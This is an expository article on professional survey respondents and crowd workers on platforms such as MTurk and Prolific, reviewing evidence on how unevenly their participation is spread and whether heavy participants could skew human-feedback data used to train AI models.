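# Professional survey takers and the concentration of influence in AI feedback data

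## Online panels, very active participants and training on human feedback

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys over the internet, usually for pay. Market researchers, pollsters and academic psychologists buy answers from these pools, and some AI developers now use them to find people to judge the output of AI systems. Some members answer one questionnaire and never come back, while others log in every day and treat the work as a job. Survey researchers use the term "professional respondents" for people who take very many surveys, usually for money. There is no agreed threshold, so each study sets its own. The broader term "highly active participant" covers anyone near the top of a platform's or dataset's ranking by number of submissions, whatever their motive, including people who take part because they enjoy giving opinions.

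Developers shape chatbots partly with recorded human preferences. Annotators are the people who judge, rank or write AI outputs for training or evaluation. If a few annotators supply a large share of the judgments, their tastes may influence the finished system more than everyone else's.

### How people get into a panel

A company that runs a probability panel draws people at random from a list covering the population and invites them; nobody can volunteer. An opt-in panel takes people who choose to join. Mercer (2024), in *Online Panel Sample Quality*, gave the American Trends Panel and AmeriSpeak as examples of probability panels, which recruit from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses. His examples of opt-in panels were Cint, Qualtrics and Prolific, and he said such panels typically find members through social media advertisements, mobile apps and customer loyalty lists. Random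 recruitment costs more and yields smaller panels. Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, wrote that probability panels had tens of thousands of members, while opt-in companies often claimed millions.

According to the same task force, opt-in companies recruit people through tick boxes on the registration forms of shopping or news sites, through banner and search advertisements, and by paying members to bring in friends. People who respond must confirm by email (the "double opt-in"), and then often fill in a profile that the company later uses to match them to studies. Very few people who see an offer accept it. One academic team showed a banner more than 17 million times and got 53,285 clicks and 3,431 members, about one member for every 5,000 displays.

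Panel members are seldom chosen at random for a particular survey. Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (2016) reported that most vendors invited members to an unspecified survey, then used software called a router to send each person who responded to an open study that needed someone of their description. Panel marketplaces do this across companies, so a buyer can draw on many panels at once. One of these, Cint's Lucid Marketplace, supplied the 11,114 US adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), through the research firm CloudResearch. Because many people belong to several panels, combining panels can reach the same person more than once. Baker and colleagues reported that when the Advertising Research Foundation ran one survey on 17 panels, it found a duplication rate of 16% or 40%, depending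 on the measure. One panel's records can therefore understate how many surveys a person takes in total.

On a crowd work platform, a website where people do small paid tasks, participants mostly choose their tasks from a list. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), opened in 2005, and Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close on September 30. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who worked there full time, lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training among the tasks. A worker could therefore use the same account to answer a psychology questionnaire and to label training data. Prolific, which Mercer counts as an opt-in panel but which also works as a crowd work platform, sells both kinds of work too, and advertises more than 200,000 participants to AI developers. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing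 Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* lists Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor among the firms now recruiting people to train models.

### Why pay per task rewards volume

Nearly all of these businesses pay for each survey or task completed. Panel vendors commonly give points, which members exchange for gift cards, air miles or cash. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, MTurk customers paid for each task they approved. Prolific sets a minimum hourly rate, but participants still earn it study by study. People who make twice as many submissions earn roughly twice as much, and they decide when to stop. In the appendix to its 2026 report, Pew Research Center concludes that small rewards without a limit on sign-ups give people a reason to take as many surveys as they can. Probability panels block the most direct way to do this, because they select members at random and people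 cannot enrol at will.

Some other platform rules concentrate work among fewer participants, while others spread it out. Prolific fills most places first come, first served, which favours people who are online when a study opens. The company calls this "rapid-responder bias". MTurk gave its best-rated workers a "Masters" status that opened tasks closed to others, and advised people who wanted it to "consistently submit a lot of high quality work". But MTurk also capped the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, some panel vendors limit how often a member may take part, and Prolific has a mechanism called adaptive rate limiting for spreading studies more evenly. Only measurement can show how much inequality remains under these rules.

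Screening out bad respondents is separate from measuring how active participants are, though people often confuse the two. Vendors look for speeding (finishing much faster than is typical) and straightlining (giving the same answer to every item in a grid), and they insert attention checks, which are questions with a known correct answer. Some also check identity when people apply. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, applicants go through more than 50 identity and behaviour checks, and 55% pass. These tools are meant to catch bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully, but they differ widely in whom they flag. In a Pew report, Mercer (2026) ran three screens on the same 11,114 people. Trap questions, such as whether the person had ever visited the International Space Station, flagged 18%. An automated prescreening service flagged nearly half. Matching names to voter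 records excluded 64%, most of whom appeared genuine. None of the three measures how active a person is. A careful worker may complete thousands of tasks, so a high count doesn't prove that the data is bad, and participants' contributions can still be very unequal after fraud is removed.

### Training on human feedback

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then adjust it using human judgments, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF relies on a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. The data consists of comparisons, each of which is one annotator's judgment that one AI response is better than another.

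1. Annotators read a prompt with two or more responses to it and say which they prefer.
2. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons, so that it gives the preferred response the higher score.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.
4. The developers collect fresh comparisons on the updated model's responses and go round again. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

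*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process slightly differently, making aggregation a separate step in which developers combine several annotators' judgments of the same responses, for instance by majority. When only one person has judged a pair of responses, developers use that person's choice. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, learn from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

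In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Response A sets out the arguments on each side in four paragraphs and makes no recommendation. Response B says yes and gives the main reason in three sentences. Both are accurate. An annotator who values balance will pick A, and one who is short of time, or who favours the charge, may pick B. The annotator may also record how strong the preference is (some early work used an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers have usually reduced this to a simple choice before fitting the reward model. Training then uses the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's identity, even if it was recorded.

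Ordinary training ignores who made each comparison, so it treats 400 comparisons from one person the same as 400 from 400 people. An annotator who submits 400 comparisons therefore adjusts the reward model 100 times as often as one who submits four, though the adjustments vary in size because the model learns less from choices it already predicts.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the annotators are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, a practised person who has done thousands of comparisons according to the rulebook is an asset. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, as in a poll, one person's answers should not enter the estimate hundreds of times. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the population, in which case unequal numbers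 of answers look much like unequal votes.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose ten annotators produce 100 comparisons between them. The table lines them up from least to most active.

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Running total | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 22 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

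The simplest measure is a top share, the share of all submissions that comes from a chosen percentage of people, counting from the most active. Here the top 10% is one person, who made 40% of the submissions, and the top 20% is two people, who together made 60%. If those two prefer short answers and the other eight prefer long ones, most of the data will favor short answers even though most of the annotators prefer long ones.

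The Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution by plotting the running total, as a share of all comparisons, against the share of people counted so far. In the example, it passes through 16% at the halfway point and 40% at the eighth person, then climbs steeply. If everyone had done ten comparisons, it would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient summarizes the gap between the diagonal and the curve as one number, the area between them divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person in a large group does everything. For these ten people, it is about 0.52.

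Published figures on concentration need careful reading because they depend on the measure, the people counted and the period covered. If annotators 1 to 9 had split their 60 comparisons evenly, the top 10% would still hold 40%, but the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.30. The choice of whom to count matters even more. If the original example also included ten people who registered but never submitted anything, the top 10% would be two people with 60% of the work, and the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.76, although the comparisons would be the same. A week's records can also rank the same people quite differently from a year's.

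### Three gaps and a chain of claims

Studies in this area compare different pairs of groups, and it is easy to misapply a result about one pair to another.

Some studies compare panel members with the public. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares answers to the same questions from three samples of each type, based on 29,937 interviews in 2021. Random recruitment does not entirely close the gap between panel members and the public. Mercer said in 2024 that probability panels have too many politically and civically engaged people, and too few conservatives, Black and Hispanic adults, and people wary of the web. This gap is separate from how many surveys members take, and would exist even if every member took exactly one a month.

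The concern about professional respondents is that the most active panel members may differ from panel members in general. Measuring that difference requires some count of each person's activity, as well as their answers. A panel can be badly unrepresentative of the public even if its most active members think like the rest, and the reverse is possible too.

The people who label AI outputs also differ from the most active panel members. Some annotators come from the same platforms as survey takers, but many do not. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and Prolific's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers "Domain Experts" alongside its other participants. A physician hired to grade medical answers, for example, may never have taken a paid survey.

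Very active participants can skew a model only under four conditions, each of which can hold or fail independently. A small share of participants must account for much of the activity, and they must differ from the other participants. They, or people like them, must also do the AI labelling, and the trained model must reflect that difference.

If the most active participants have, on average, the same preferences as everyone else, their larger share of the data does not change the average preference, but that average rests on fewer independent opinions and one person's quirks weigh more. A finding that busy panel members follow politics more closely does not establish that they prefer different chatbot answers. A feedback dataset might also be as concentrated as a survey panel but come from entirely different people, in which case the survey research is only a helpful analogy. Even a skewed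 set of comparisons may have little effect on the model if annotators agree on most pairs, if the developer limits how many comparisons one person can contribute, or if AI-generated feedback makes up much of the training data. The most direct way to check for an effect is to train two models on the same comparisons, one in the ordinary way and one with every annotator given equal weight, and see whether they behave differently.

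## Platform records of who does the work

Panel and crowd work platforms record every submission, so their operators can see how unevenly work is divided among participants, but they seldom publish this information. Amazon did not disclose even the number of active MTurk workers, so outside researchers had to use partial records, either from a company that handled studies on MTurk or from several laboratories that pooled their participant lists. Prolific has released a few figures. The best-known figure for commercial survey panels is a 2006 claim that nobody outside the company behind it could check.

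### Amazon Mechanical Turk

The largest set of records comes from TurkPrime, now called CloudResearch, which provided software that researchers used for running studies on MTurk. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019), by the company's own research team, analysed US workers' activity from January 2016 to April 2019. Each year, about 80,000 to 85,000 of these workers took at least one study through TurkPrime. The 72.4% of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did 12.3% of the work. The 11.3% who had completed more than 5,000 did nearly two-thirds, and the most active 5.7%, about 4,845 people in a typical year, did 42.2%.

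On average, workers in the top group each did about 44 times as many TurkPrime tasks as those who had done fewer than 1,000. If everyone within each group had done the same number of tasks, these shares would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.67. Workers within a group surely differed, so the true coefficient must be higher.

Robinson and colleagues had to infer each worker's experience from the studies they took. Researchers can restrict a study to people who have completed, say, 500 tasks, so anyone who took that study must have done at least 500. The team classed each worker by the highest requirement they had met. An experienced worker who only took studies with low requirements would be classed as a beginner, so the experienced groups are probably somewhat too small. The 42% also combines two measures, because experience covers a worker's whole history on MTurk while the tasks counted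 are only those posted through TurkPrime. TurkPrime's customers were mainly researchers, so the figure is weak evidence about the data-processing jobs that businesses posted directly.

Laboratories' own records show a milder version of the same pattern. In the early 2010s a group of psychologists pooled 132 academic studies run on MTurk, with 16,408 submissions from 7,498 workers. The most prolific 1% of workers made 11% of the submissions, and the most prolific 10% made 41%. MTurk by default let a worker take each study only once, so no worker could have made more than 132 submissions, and this limit alone would hold down the top share.

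The same people also take part in studies at different laboratories. *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) combined the records of seven laboratories in the US, Europe and Australia from January 2012 to March 2015, covering 114,460 sessions by 33,408 workers. Of these workers, 36% had taken part in studies at more than one of the seven. The full overlap was almost certainly larger, because hundreds of other laboratories were also recruiting on MTurk. Workers also returned to the same laboratory, and at one, only 27% of submissions came from people who had done nothing else for it.

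### Prolific

Prolific published its figures in a blog post using data from December 2019. In one week, the most active 5% of participants made 20% of the responses. Among people who had completed a study in the previous 90 days, half had made at least 44 submissions since joining. The company admitted that the distribution was less even than it was aiming for, but pointed out that the top 5% on MTurk did 40% of the tasks.

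That comparison is weaker than it looks because the MTurk figure sorts people by lifetime experience and covers more than three years, while Prolific's covers seven days. Over a longer period, many occasional participants enter the count with one or two studies each, which tends to raise the top share. A longer period also averages out one-off busy weeks, which tends to lower it. The published numbers don't show which effect would be larger on Prolific.

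Newer data describe regular users rather than the whole platform. For *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) recruited 1,632 people in Great Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, all active on online platforms within the previous month. Prolific's records of the last working week, obtained for 1,377 of them, showed an average of 13.4 tasks (standard deviation 9.4) and earnings of about £22. Most of these people had other jobs. Across the full sample, Prolific's registry showed an average of 795 approved submissions per person, after an average of 2.7 years on the platform. The standard deviation of that total was 899. Because the count cannot go below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests a long tail of people with far more submissions than the rest.

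The difference between 44 and 795 doesn't show growth, because the 2019 number is a median for everyone recently active and the newer one is an average for a selected group. Adamo and Cantarella also opened their study in batches of about 50 places, mostly around midday on Mondays and Tuesdays, which probably favoured people who were watching for work. Averages like these also can't show what share of the work the most active participants do. A Gini coefficient for Prolific submissions appeared in 2026, but it comes from donated records, which a later section covers.

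### Commercial panels and the comScore claim

Heavy survey-taking predates online panels. According to Quirk's, a market research magazine, Bickart and Schmittlein estimated in 1999 that 4% to 5% of US adults gave more than half of all survey responses across all methods of data collection.

The most quoted statistic about online panels is that fewer than 1% of the members of the ten largest US panels were responsible for 34% of completed questionnaires. It came from comScore, a company that measures internet use. *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels* (Hillygus, Jackson and Young, 2014) repeats it in its opening paragraph, taking it from a 2006 work by Grover and Vriens. The claim goes back at least to October 2006, when comScore's chairman, Gian Fulgoni, presented it at an industry conference in Los Angeles (Daily Research News Online, *Online Survey Addiction Skewing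 Results?*, November 2006). Fulgoni had said in 2005 that 0.25% of internet households took more than 30% of online surveys. Many internet households belong to no panel, so the two percentages have different bases and neither confirms the other.

The claim has a named speaker and a date, but neither the news report nor Hillygus and colleagues explain how comScore counted questionnaires or over what period. It is therefore poor evidence for the exact figure of 34%, though it is reasonable evidence that the industry was worried in 2006.

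Panel companies replied that they had the problem under control. An executive at Research Now told Daily Research News Online that belonging to several panels was much less common in Europe than in the US. Yet Hillygus and colleagues cite a Dutch study from the same year in which 62% of the members of 19 panels belonged to more than one. They also cite a 2005 comparison of seven panels, in which the median member had taken between six and 31 surveys in the previous year, depending on the panel, so an industry-wide figure would hide large differences between companies. By 2010, Baker and colleagues reported, trade associations were writing new quality guidelines, and panel companies were developing ways to validate members and remove duplicates.

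### How very active people fill a study

A study on one of these platforms draws disproportionately on the most active members. Suppose a pool has 1,000 members, of whom 100 take 20 studies a week each and 900 take one each. The 100 fill 2,000 of the week's 2,900 places, so 10% of the pool takes 69% of the places. If those places are divided among 29 studies of 100 places each, a typical study gets 69 of the very active members and 31 of the others.

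Nobody has taken the study twice, so the researcher sees 100 different people and has no duplicate entries to remove. The researcher would notice the problem only by asking participants how many studies they take or by comparing participant lists with other researchers.

Psychologists pooled the records of 132 MTurk studies, then posted a new survey for 300 US workers from an account with no history on the platform. About a quarter of the respondents were among the most prolific 10% of workers in the pooled records.

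When an AI developer recruits annotators this way, very active people are more likely to join the project. If the developer doesn't limit how many comparisons each person can do, these people may also do more than other annotators.

### Counting the people in the pool

Unequal activity also makes it hard to say how many people are available. Ecologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see all at once, called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a pond, catch some, tag them and put them back. Later, catch some more and see how many have tags. If five fish have tags and a quarter of the second catch turns out to be tagged, the pond holds about 20. In symbols,

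N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total. For crowd workers, a study is a catch and the worker's account number is the tag.

Stewart and colleagues used a more elaborate version that allows for people joining and leaving. They estimated that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 MTurk workers in any three months, at a time when Amazon advertised 500,000. Half of this pool left within about seven months, and new workers replaced them.

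Simple capture-recapture assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to be sampled. In the pool of 1,000 people above, two 100-place studies in different weeks would share 48.6 people on average, nearly all of them from the very active hundred. The formula would then give 100 × 100 / 48.6, or about 206 people, roughly a fifth of the true number. This estimate is still meaningful as the number of equally active people who would produce the same overlap.

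Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, worked out the general rule. If a stands for each person's readiness to take part, the expected overlap is

m = (n₁ × n₂ / N) × (1 + Var(a) / E(a)²)

where E(a) is the average readiness and Var(a) its variance. When everyone is equally keen, the variance is zero and the simple formula holds. The more people differ, the larger the overlap and the lower the estimate.

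They tested this on MTurk with a short demographic survey that paid five cents. From March 2015 to July 2017 they posted a fresh copy every 15 minutes, each open to one worker, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. They received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. The survey drew 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, and 593 answered in both months, so the simple formula gives about 13,400 workers. The average estimate was about 12,000 after allowing for people who left.

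If that had been right, each worker would have had about a one in four chance of answering in any month, and most would have appeared around seven times in 28 months. Instead, far more people than expected appeared only once, and more than expected appeared very often. Difallah and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the variation in workers' readiness to answer. It implied that 78% of workers would never have appeared in the survey, which put the total number of workers at about 178,800. A more cautious method gave a lower bound of 97,579.

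Difallah and colleagues present the low estimates as a serious mistake, and criticise Stewart and colleagues for assuming that all workers were equally likely to take part. Stewart and colleagues had noticed that some people took part more often than their model predicted. When they reran the analysis without those people, the estimated reach of all seven laboratories combined rose only slightly, from 11,800 workers to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues reply that leaving out the most frequent participants does not solve the problem, because the remaining workers still differ in how likely they are to take part.

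The mathematics supports them on that point, but the two totals also measure different things. The 178,800 figure includes everyone available at some time in 28 months, while 12,000 is an estimate for a given moment. Difallah and colleagues estimated that half the workforce left every 404 days, so turnover must account for some of the gap. TurkPrime's records show that many people passed through, with 250,810 workers worldwide completing at least one task there, though a small laboratory could still keep recruiting the same few thousand.

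### Why the work concentrates

The most productive workers may differ from the rest more in how they find tasks than in how many hours they work. In the psychologists' survey of 300 workers, they did not report spending more time on MTurk, but they were more likely to keep a list of favourite researchers and watch for their studies. Long hours can still help, because people who spend more time on a platform see more of the tasks that appear.

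Study places usually go to whoever takes them first, so speed matters. *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science*, a 2017 review by Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, says that small studies tend to over-represent the savviest workers, who use software and online communities to find work. *Tapped Out or Barely Tapped*, a summary of the TurkPrime research by Moss, Rosenzweig and Litman, says the most active workers are more likely to have tools that automatically grab the best-paid tasks.

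The seven laboratories' records fit this account. Stewart and colleagues sorted studies by the number of places posted at once and estimated that the smallest batches, of up to 30 places, drew on 3,400 workers, while the largest, of more than 200, drew on 11,400. A big batch stays open long enough for slower people to find it. The estimated pool was smaller for better-paid tasks, falling from 8,400 workers for the worst-paid quarter to 6,200 for the best-paid. Active workers may have been quicker to take the better-paid tasks. The laboratories also differed in other ways, such as how they described their studies and when they posted them, so these are patterns rather than experimental results.

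Robinson and colleagues put most of the blame on researchers. To protect data quality, most researchers admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95% and at least 100 completed tasks. This excluded the approximately 35% of workers who had completed fewer than 100 tasks.

This filter seems to explain less than Robinson and colleagues believe. In their data, 35% of workers had done fewer than 100 tasks and 72.4% had done fewer than 1,000, so about 37% had done between 100 and 999. These workers met the usual experience requirement but did at most 12.3% of the work. Some studies demanded much more experience, which would have shut out part of this group too. But Robinson and colleagues expected that even a study with no filter would fill almost entirely with workers who had done at least 1,000 tasks. If they were right, dropping the filter would not be enough, and they recommend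 excluding very experienced workers from some studies or reserving places by experience level. The filter may do more harm indirectly, if newcomers who cannot get into studies give up before they reach 100 tasks.

Platform rules can reduce concentration. When many people are active and places are scarce, Prolific's adaptive rate limiting gives priority to those who have spent less time on studies recently. When studies fill slowly, Prolific loosens the limit so that frequent participants can take more. The company acknowledges that tighter limits slow data collection, so it has a commercial reason not to make them too strict. Concentration on Prolific therefore depends partly on demand. A surge of new work, including labelling for AI developers, would tend to loosen the limits and allow the most active people to do more of it.

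### What the logs leave out

An operator's records cover only its own platform. Ipsos' *Heavier Responders in Online Survey Research* (2006), a joint study by research companies, noted that a firm can limit its own invitations but not those from other firms. Hillygus and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 US and British panels in which the average member belonged to four panels. A cap on one platform may also lead people to work more on another instead of reducing the total work they do.

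Logs record accounts, and an account is not always one person. A worker with two accounts looks like two moderately active people, which makes the work seem more evenly spread than it is, while a couple who share an account look like one very busy person. The 2017 review describes multiple submissions from the same internet address as reasonably rare on MTurk, but even a small number could matter if they come mostly from the few thousand people who do the most work.

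Difallah and colleagues left open whether a worker's readiness to take part carries over from one task to the next, so people who take many surveys may not do a lot of labelling.

Platform logs don't record workers' opinions. Difallah and colleagues came closest to describing the most active workers, because their survey recorded both participation and basic facts about each worker. Readiness to take part had no statistically significant relationship with gender, household income or household size. Older workers were slightly more likely to take part, and workers in India had 46% higher odds of doing so. But the survey didn't cover politics, values or taste.

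## Surveys that ask panel members about themselves

Researchers can link activity to opinions by adding a question or two to a survey, asking how many other surveys people have taken lately or how many panels they belong to. They then compare the opinions of people who report a lot of activity with those of people who report little. The method is cheap and covers activity on every panel. But it relies on people to report their activity accurately, and researchers disagree widely on how many surveys are too many. In the research that Hillygus and colleagues reviewed, some considered four surveys a month excessive and others set the threshold at 30.

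### Heavy survey takers and politics

In a long political survey around the 2010 congressional elections, Hillygus and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults from YouGov's opt-in panel how many surveys they had taken in the past four weeks and how many panels they belonged to. On average, respondents reported 4.5 surveys and 2.25 panel memberships. The researchers mostly treated both numbers as continuous measures, but they also compared people who had taken at least five surveys with everyone else.

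| | Five or more surveys | Fewer than five |
|---|---|---|
| Answered all four political knowledge questions correctly | 31% | 51% |
| Interested in politics "most of the time" | 53% | 70% |
| Said they voted in 2010 | 76% | 95% |
| Took part in at least one other political activity | 38% | 51% |
| Called themselves moderate | 30% | 20% |

On the sliding scales, nearly all these differences remained after adjusting for age, race, gender, income, education, marital status and full-time work. The exception was the link between the number of surveys and other political activities, which was not statistically significant.

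Hillygus and colleagues suspect that motive explains the pattern. People who rarely take surveys probably finished this one because they like politics, while frequent survey takers did it for the reward and would have answered questions on any other topic just as readily. The researchers didn't ask the YouGov respondents about their motives, so this explanation is untested. In a separate MTurk survey, however, they found that frequent survey takers were more likely to give money as their main reason.

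Another possibility is that taking surveys changes people, an effect researchers call panel conditioning. But panel conditioning would probably have had the opposite effect, since earlier studies found that people who stay in long-running political panels become more interested in politics and do better on knowledge questions.

In political knowledge and turnout, the frequent survey takers were closer to the public than the occasional ones. Among people who belonged to a single panel, 91% knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, compared with 74% of those in three or more panels. In a telephone survey of randomly chosen Americans a few months later, the figure was 38%, though control of the House had just changed hands, which may have made the question harder. Self-reported turnout was 89% among single-panel members and 74% among those in three or more, compared with 45.5%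 of eligible citizens in a large government survey. Excluding professional respondents, as some researchers recommend, would therefore have made this sample less like the public. By contrast, Pew Research Center found in its 2026 report that removing bogus respondents reduced error on most measures.

People who take many surveys seem to differ in personality from the general public. *The consequences of personality biases in online panels for measuring public opinion* (Valentino, Zhirkov and colleagues, 2020) compared the online and face-to-face samples of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in 2012 and 2016. The online respondents were less open to new experiences than the face-to-face respondents and more conservative on a range of issues, especially in 2012, when they came from a large panel of experienced members. Openness also fell as the number of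 surveys a person had completed rose. The proposed explanation is that repeatedly answering questionnaires alone puts off people who like novelty. The measure of openness was crude, using only two items from a ten-item personality test, but people who score high on it tend to hold more liberal views, so the result is relevant to opinions as well as personality.

### Do frequent survey takers give worse answers?

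In the YouGov sample, frequent survey takers spent slightly longer on the questionnaire than others, averaging 44 minutes against 39, despite the common concern that people who take surveys for money will rush. They were no more likely to straightline, or give the same answer to a series of questions. They were also much less likely to drop out before the second round of questions after the election. In a statistical model, the estimated risk of dropping out was 15% for someone who had taken one survey in the past month and below 1% for someone who had taken 30.

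People who took many surveys skipped more questions, said "don't know" more often and typed more junk into text boxes. But when Hillygus and colleagues adjusted for political knowledge, five of the six links between heavy participation and these habits were no longer statistically significant. Many of these people may not have known the answer, in which case "don't know" was a valid response.

*Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* (Zhang, Antoun and colleagues, 2019) used four US surveys from 2008 to 2011, each with about 2,400 opt-in panel members. It sorted people into professionals, average members and novices by how many surveys they had completed and how many panels they belonged to. Professionals were the oldest group and the most likely to have joined for money, but novices were the most likely to give low-quality answers.

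Zhang and colleagues suggest that professionals take the work more seriously than researchers had assumed. Some of the difference between professionals and novices may also arise because careless members leave the panel before they complete many surveys. Panel companies expel members who fail their checks, and other careless members may lose interest and quit. A comparison of novices and professionals at one point in time can't separate people who improved from people who were careful from the start.

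Evidence from the Netherlands is also fairly reassuring. Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, analysed a survey that ran on 19 panels covering 90% of the respondents in Dutch online market research. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow similar patterns, rather than setting a cutoff in advance. It produced four types of respondent, ranging from professional to altruistic, and the professionals did not appear to be a great threat to data quality. According to Hillygus and colleagues, an earlier report on the same survey classed 17% of the sample as professional and found that the professionals no longer differed from other respondents after adjustment for gender, income and how urban their area was.

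Professionals tended to finish faster than others in both the Dutch study and the one by Zhang and colleagues, but they were no more likely to straightline (give the same answer to every item in a grid). Their speed is hard to interpret, because someone who has seen hundreds of rating grids can read a new one quickly without being careless.

None of this shows that heavy participants hold typical opinions. A person can read every question carefully, pass every attention check and still have unusual tastes.

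### Shopping habits and the research industry

Market researchers have studied tastes more closely, and they disagree. In *Are hyperactive respondents different?*, Gittelman and Trimarchi argue that frequent survey takers are a distinct kind of consumer. They collected 18,561 responses from 17 US online sources between May 2008 and February 2010, and used 37 questions about shopping to sort people into four types of buyer. Nearly half of those who took three or fewer surveys a month belonged to a type that bought technology, downloaded music and used credit instead of waiting. People who took more than 30 a month were disproportionately of a type that used coupons and bought American-made products. Perhaps surprisingly, light participants more often belonged to the group that used social networks, instant messaging and video downloads.

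Age could explain much of this. Gittelman and Trimarchi used quotas to match the whole sample to the census on age, income, gender and ethnicity, but that doesn't make heavy and light participants match each other. If the heavy participants were older, as Zhang and colleagues found in surveys from the same years, one would expect them to use more coupons and download less music. Gittelman and Trimarchi also had a commercial interest in the result. They ran a research firm, Mktg, Inc., and recommended that clients blend respondents from several sources and monitor the mix over time, which is work that research firms sell.

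Other industry studies found much less. Hillygus and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of 3,054 measures in which only 4.6% differed significantly between "hyperactive" panel members and the rest, about what chance would produce at the conventional 5% threshold. But the analysis counted anyone active in two or more panels as hyperactive, a definition that would include more than half of the YouGov sample. Such a broad definition groups many ordinary members with the heavy participants, which makes a difference harder to detect.

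The 2006 joint study by Ipsos and other research companies found significant differences between people who answered more than ten surveys a month and those who answered fewer, but concluded that the first group was too small to bias the overall results. Whether the group is small enough depends on the panel, and a company that sells access to panel members has reason to prefer a reassuring answer. Survey Sampling International, a sample supplier, argued in a 2005 white paper that frequent respondents' answers matched real consumer behaviour better than other people's.

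### Panel members compared with the public

Probability panels have frequent survey takers too, though fewer of them. Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Research on "Professional Respondents" in Nonprobability Panels*, describe a 2022 survey of 3,331 members of AmeriSpeak and 5,855 opt-in panel members. The median number of surveys taken in the past 30 days was three for AmeriSpeak members and ten for opt-in members. The opt-in average was over 20, more than twice the median, so a minority reported very large numbers. Hansen and colleagues also write that opt-in members belong to two to three times as many panels, but that comparison is between a 2020 survey of AmeriSpeak members and older published figures for opt-in panels. They work for NORC, the research organisation that owns AmeriSpeak and advertises that its customers need not worry about professional respondents.

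Their brief also mistakes a difference among opt-in panel members for a difference between members and the US public. It cites Hillygus and colleagues as evidence that members know less about politics than the public and are more extreme. Hillygus and colleagues compared members with one another, and found that the most active knew less than other members and were more moderate. As a group, the members knew far more than the public.

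The studies below compare a platform's participants with the public, which helps show who is in the pool from which AI developers may draw annotators. They do not measure how heavy participants differ from light ones.

Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues (2025), in *Who are the online panelists*, avoided relying on any single panel by finding panel members within a random sample of the French population. They used a 2022 government survey of 14,892 people, of whom 712 said they were or had been members of an online panel. Panel members were younger and more educated than other people. Among recent internet users, 22% of panel members had expressed opinions on civic or political issues online, compared with 12% of others, and 18% had taken part in online votes or consultations, compared with 9%. They were also more than twice as likely to have made a request, claim or complaint on a government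 website (12% compared with 5%).

Among these panel members, 78% gave money as a reason for joining. The 257 who gave it as their only reason didn't differ significantly from the other 455 in any of the behaviours that Legleye and colleagues examined. This is some evidence against a sharp divide between members motivated by money and enthusiasts, although a comparison of groups this small could miss moderate differences, and we can't tell how many surveys people take from their reasons for joining. About two-thirds of the 712 had already left their panels.

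Unpaid panels can attract political enthusiasts. For *On the Internet, No One Knows You're an Activist*, Hopkins and Gorton (2024) worked with the survey firm Civiqs to recruit 11,000 Pennsylvanians between 2020 and 2022. They checked members' turnout against official voting records instead of relying on their memories. Of the members they could match, 87% had voted in the 2018 midterm election and 72% in the 2020 primary, compared with 58% and 34% statewide. Members also gave to campaigns and attended Trump rallies at far higher rates than other Pennsylvanians. The researchers tried to recruit less engaged people, but few joined. Because nobody was paid, the study is limited evidence about people who take surveys for income. Pay may draw in some of the people Hopkins and Gorton could not recruit, which would fit the pattern Hillygus and colleagues found.

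### Attitudes to AI on Prolific

Prolific supplies annotators as well as survey respondents, so its participants' views of AI matter more here than their voting records. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked two samples of US adults the same questions in November and December 2024 for *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, a report from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. One sample was 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, and the other was 1,099 people whom the report calls the Ipsos sample.

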